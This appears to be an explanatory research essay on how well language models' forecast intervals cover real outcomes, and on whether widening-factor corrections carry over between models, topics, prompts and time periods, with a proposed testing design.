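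All of these quantities can grow faster and faster and then suddenly stop. To isolate the cause, the researchers simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention reduced transmission, and the correlation was −0.62. It was +0.61 on series that grew in a straight line before a drop. Influenza, whose outbreaks overshoot less, showed no reversal. The problem is therefore probably limited to explosive growth that can end abruptly, which most everyday forecasts don't involve. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and inflation cases because growth had already reversed, so we can't use them to estimate how often the problem arises.

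On the game forecasts at the longest horizon, stronger models gave wider intervals (the correlation between capability and width was +0.73), and the share of outcomes below their 90th percentiles was closer to 90%. But averaged across all the models, only 61% of outcomes fell below the 90th percentile in the game, and only 21% did for measles at 16 weeks. The models' 80% intervals for measles at 16 weeks therefore contained at most 21% of outcomes.

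Merrill and colleagues attribute the long-horizon result to upper percentiles that were far too high for routine outbreaks. But the measles coverage shows that the upper percentiles were usually too low. Both could be true if a few forecasts were enormously too high, and some models did have average errors above 100,000 cases. In one forecast of Brazilian hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6's median was about seven million times too high, even though its reasoning included the possibility that a currency reform would stabilise prices. An interval containing both that median and the true value would be too wide to be useful. Scoring the forecasts on a logarithmic scale would show how much of the long-horizon result comes from such cases.

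A correction fitted to an older model could therefore raise upper bounds that a newer model has already raised, while doing nothing useful about rare, gigantic errors. A change in training alone could also make a correction wrong. Merrill and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. After that training, errors on the longest forecasts were at least ten times as large for 41% of the simulated epidemics with the smaller model and 63% with the larger one.

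Prompt wording matters too. Telling the models that the measles figures described a communicable disease weakened the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. An existing correction is therefore untested once someone adds even a helpful sentence to the prompt.

### Moving a correction between language models

The table uses published coverage figures to estimate roughly how a correction made for one language model or topic would perform on another. The estimates assume that errors are normally distributed around the centre of each interval, as in the earlier calculation of implied widening factors.

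| Factor fitted to | Factor | Used on | Target | Resulting coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, forecasts | 1.4 | GPT-5.4, forecasts | 90% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, forecasts | 1.3 | DeepSeek v3.2, forecasts | 90% | 74% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, forecasts | 1.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, forecasts | 90% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, population statistics | 3.5 | GPT-5.2, population statistics | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, forecasts | 1.9 | Claude Opus 4.5, population statistics | 95% | 72% |

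Applying a correction from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 looks safe, at least on average. Applying one across companies or topics looks much riskier, even with the same model. These figures are probably optimistic where coverage falls short, because they leave out the noise from fitting a factor to a limited number of answers. The prompts also differ in the last row, so the topic may not explain the whole gap.

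Later dates may be less of a problem when conditions are fairly stable. Corrections fitted to earlier data improved average coverage on later dates in the study of time-series models, and kept it close to the target in the study of British electricity prices. But neither study tested a language model or changed the forecasting model partway through.

To test a correction properly, researchers could ask two generations of a company's models for 90% intervals on the same questions, covering at least ten topics and two periods. They would fit the correction to the older model's answers to questions from the earlier period, leaving out one topic. They would then test it on fresh questions of the same kind, before changing the topic, period and model one at a time and finally all together. With 200 test questions in each condition, the standard error at 80% coverage is 2.8 points, so a fall in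 coverage from 90% to 80% would be clear.

All the answers would have to be published after the newer model's knowledge cutoff. A separate set of questions with older answers would show how much memorisation shrinks the correction. The researchers should also report interval scores to show whether a correction is too large.

Much of this can be tested with existing data. Qin and Andriushchenko have several models' intervals for the same questions, and so do Hobor and colleagues. Fitting a widening factor to one model or dataset and testing it on the others would take little more than an afternoon, though neither collection could settle whether the factor works for the newest models.

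### Fixed factors

A fixed widening factor isn't fitted to a calibration set, so memorised answers can't make it too small unless they affected the study it came from. But it gives the intended coverage only if errors stay the same size relative to the model's intervals. If a new model halves both its errors and its interval widths, the old factor still works. If it halves the widths but its errors fall by only a quarter, the errors are 1.5 times as large relative to the intervals, and 90% coverage falls to 73%, as it would with a fitted factor.

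Widening intervals by more than necessary leaves some room for errors to grow, but makes the intervals too wide until they do. Widening GPT-5.4's forecast intervals by the human factor of 2.4 would keep coverage above 90% until its errors grew by about 70% relative to the interval widths. For DeepSeek v3.2, the limit is about 27%. The same factor is already too small for Claude Opus 4.5's intervals for population statistics, which need a factor of 3.5.

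With either kind of correction, you can detect a large failure by checking a small set of new questions with known answers. For example, you could check 20 questions and refit the correction if 15 or fewer of the 90% intervals contain the truth. If coverage is still 90%, you would refit unnecessarily about 4% of the time. If the errors have doubled and coverage has fallen to 59%, you would miss the problem about 4% of the time. If coverage has fallen only to 80%, you would catch the problem just 37% of the time.
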